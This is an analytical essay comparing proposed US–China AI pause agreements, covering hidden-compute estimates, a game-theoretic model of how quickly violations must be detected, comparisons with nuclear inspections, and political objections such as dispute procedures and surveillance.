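Plan A assumes that a secret project would have about 500,000 H100e at the start of 2029, when the world would have about 200 million. The world total is plausible, since about 16 million were running at the end of 2025, and growth of 2.5 times a year would bring that to 250 million by the end of 2028. The hidden chips would be only 0.25% of the total, which is consistent with missing 1.5% if that figure refers to China's own chips and China has about a sixth of the world's.

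The secret project could still build models that are dangerous by today's standards. In 100 days at 40% utilization, its half a million H100e could perform 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, almost twice the training compute of GPT-6 Astra. But the authors argue that it would progress very slowly. About half of the declared chips would be used for research and development, giving the public projects 200 times as much compute as the secret project, which couldn't buy more. The authors calculate that the secret project would need over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI. They also think somebody would very likely discover a project of this size, though they are less sure of that.

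Leaked algorithms would shorten the decade considerably. If the secret project learned of every new method, and methods became three times as efficient each year, then after just under five years its 500,000 H100e could do as much as 100 million could with 2029 methods. This would take ten years only if the methods available to the project improved by less than 1.7-fold a year.

Plan A tries to prevent this by slowing algorithmic progress and getting most improvement from additional chips. But it also requires companies to publish their research so that outsiders can judge the risks, and a secret project could read it too. The scenario itself describes a breakthrough that would be "a huge gift" to any such project. It is hard to publish research and still keep a secret project a decade behind, and this seems to me the weakest part of the plan's technical case.

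**Dispersing the chips** would make the project harder to find. If each site stayed under 10,000 H100e, the project would need just over 50 sites, all too small for satellites to find reliably. One large training run across these sites would be difficult. Google has trained Gemini models across several large data centers, but training over many small, loosely connected sites has stayed far below frontier scale. Experiments and AI researchers working in parallel need much less communication, so the project could divide them among sites fairly easily.

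**A far more efficient method** would do the most damage. In the online discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic predicted that researchers would probably find an algorithm that achieves superhuman ability on modest hardware, in which case locating 98.5% of the chips would achieve little. Another participant thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. The critic wanted to restrict publication and have Chinese and American officials constantly present in each other's laboratories. Somebody replied that both governments would then learn of the efficient method, and either could use it in secret.

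Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips a country might hide. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, which exceeds Plan A's figure of 500,000. These chips will be old by 2029, and China might declare them as part of a deal. If it didn't, the customer records Plan A relies on would be least useful for finding these chips, because smugglers falsify such records.

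The two proposals also judge hidden chips differently. Plan A focuses on their share of the total, since the public projects keep advancing. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number. Each view suits its own proposal. If everyone else stops, even a small secret project could eventually take the lead.

### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

An agreement can survive some cheating if the other side has time to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how this time shrinks during a pause. In the model, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if only the leader stops. Catching up takes longer than six months because the follower progresses mostly by copying the leader's methods, and has less left to copy as the gap closes.

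During a joint pause, the gap between the two countries stays the same, but both keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of compute, so research speed doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating one year into the pause would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years would catch up in 5.7 months.

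Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster as the pause goes on, which costs more. A country will cooperate only if deterring the other costs no more than it gains from the agreement:

ln[(T − R) ÷ (C − R)] ÷ w ≤ (C − R) ÷ η

Here C is the value of a pause that both countries respect, R is the value of a race, T is the value of cheating without being stopped, w is the response time in months, and η is the cost of monitoring. The left side is the lowest detection rate, in findings per month, that makes cheating unattractive, and the right side is the highest rate a country would pay for.

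Gan sets C at 2.5, R at 1, T at 3.2 and η at 27. The logarithm is then 0.383 and the right side is 0.056, so the response time must be at least 6.9 months. After month 18.9 of the pause, the follower's catch-up time is less than 6.9 months.

| Change to the example | Cooperation possible until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | Month 25.5 |
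| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting development takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. Month 31.8 is also the latest start the example can cover, because its pause lasts 36 months and a cheater who started later couldn't catch up before it ended. Plan A's pause would last five years.

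The dates depend on numbers that Gan chose for illustration. No evidence supports the values of C, R and T or the cost of monitoring, and the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgment. Gan also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. With the much higher risks of catastrophe in the AI Futures Project's example, cooperation is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader wouldn't carry out its threat to restart.

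Even when the condition holds, it offers little protection against catastrophe. At the start of the pause, the cheapest monitoring that deters cheating has only a 32% chance of catching a cheater in time. Reducing a cheater's chance of success from 68% to 5% would take 0.25 findings a month, more than four times as many as either country would pay for in the example.

On the other hand, Gan's follower cheats with its entire research program, which could happen only if inspectors missed what was going on inside known data centers. A project with 1.5% of the country's chips would be much slower. Gan gives a simpler formula that holds the follower's research speed constant:

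catch-up time = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

In this formula, δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is the initial ratio of copying to the follower's own research. With a u of 3.9 and a δ of 13%, catching up takes 12 months. With 1.5% of the chips, the follower's own research runs at about an eighth of its former speed, u rises to 32, and catching up takes 26 months. It would probably take longer in practice, because in the formula, copying uses no chips.

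The dates are less convincing than the general result, which is that a pause in training becomes easier to break each year if chips keep accumulating. Capping chip production during the pause would keep the response time from shrinking in this way, but it would cost the chip industry far more than a limit on training would.

### The comparison with nuclear inspections

Baker and colleagues started from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The comparison works well for physical things, because inspectors can count chips, seal rooms, visit at short notice and watch the few relevant factories. Like the nuclear agency, the inspectors would report violations and leave punishment to governments.

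Verification works less well for what happens inside a data center. Inspectors have to find out what a chip computed without learning the company's secrets, and a country has to prove that it did nothing else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists the conflict between transparency and security and the burden of proving a negative among the main challenges. Arms control has faced these problems too, but a data center inspector could learn something more useful than a missile count, such as a training method.

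Inspectors would also have to look for smaller and smaller amounts of compute, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, while the uranium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Radar can detect nuclear missiles in flight, which gives a clear warning of an attack, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on Plan A, points out that the equivalent warning for AI would come from a panel of experts who often disagree.

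Nuclear history is also a poor guide to how long a deal would last. According to *Introducing Plan A*, the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades before their suspension in 2023 and expiry in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. *Introducing Plan A* concludes that the countries should use the time well and finish within a decade or two. The MIRI agreement might have to last longer than that.

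### Political objections

Plan A lets each country destroy the other's compute, but a country that does so loses its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before a country resorts to this. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue over whether to ban a new technique, threaten each other and eventually agree. Without such a procedure, a government would hesitate to give a rival this much power over its economy, especially if the rival depended less on AI and might gain from destroying everyone's chips.

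The authors reply that even a loose deal with shared information would be better than the present situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure. The comparison with having no deal is fair, but it doesn't give either government a reason to sign.

The authors also doubt that China would want such an intrusive agreement. They put the American lead in models at perhaps eight months, and China leads in batteries, robots, electricity and much else. They concede that their case would be much weaker if China caught up or didn't consider a gap of a few months dangerous, and add that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal.

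Surveillance is a bigger problem here than in domestic chip regulation, because governments could physically access the unencrypted text that people exchange with AI. Under Plan A, only 100,000 H100e worldwide would come with a guarantee that nobody keeps users' data. Its authors say the plan would still work with much more private computing, and argue that other likely futures would be worse for privacy. Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse their agreement, but expect a race to superintelligence to concentrate power even more.

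Neither proposal is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development, so they suggest starting with measures that build confidence and make projects more transparent. After Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Engineers can't finish the verification equipment without knowing what an agreement would cover. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, written by developers of verification tools, asks governments and companies which claims they most need to check.
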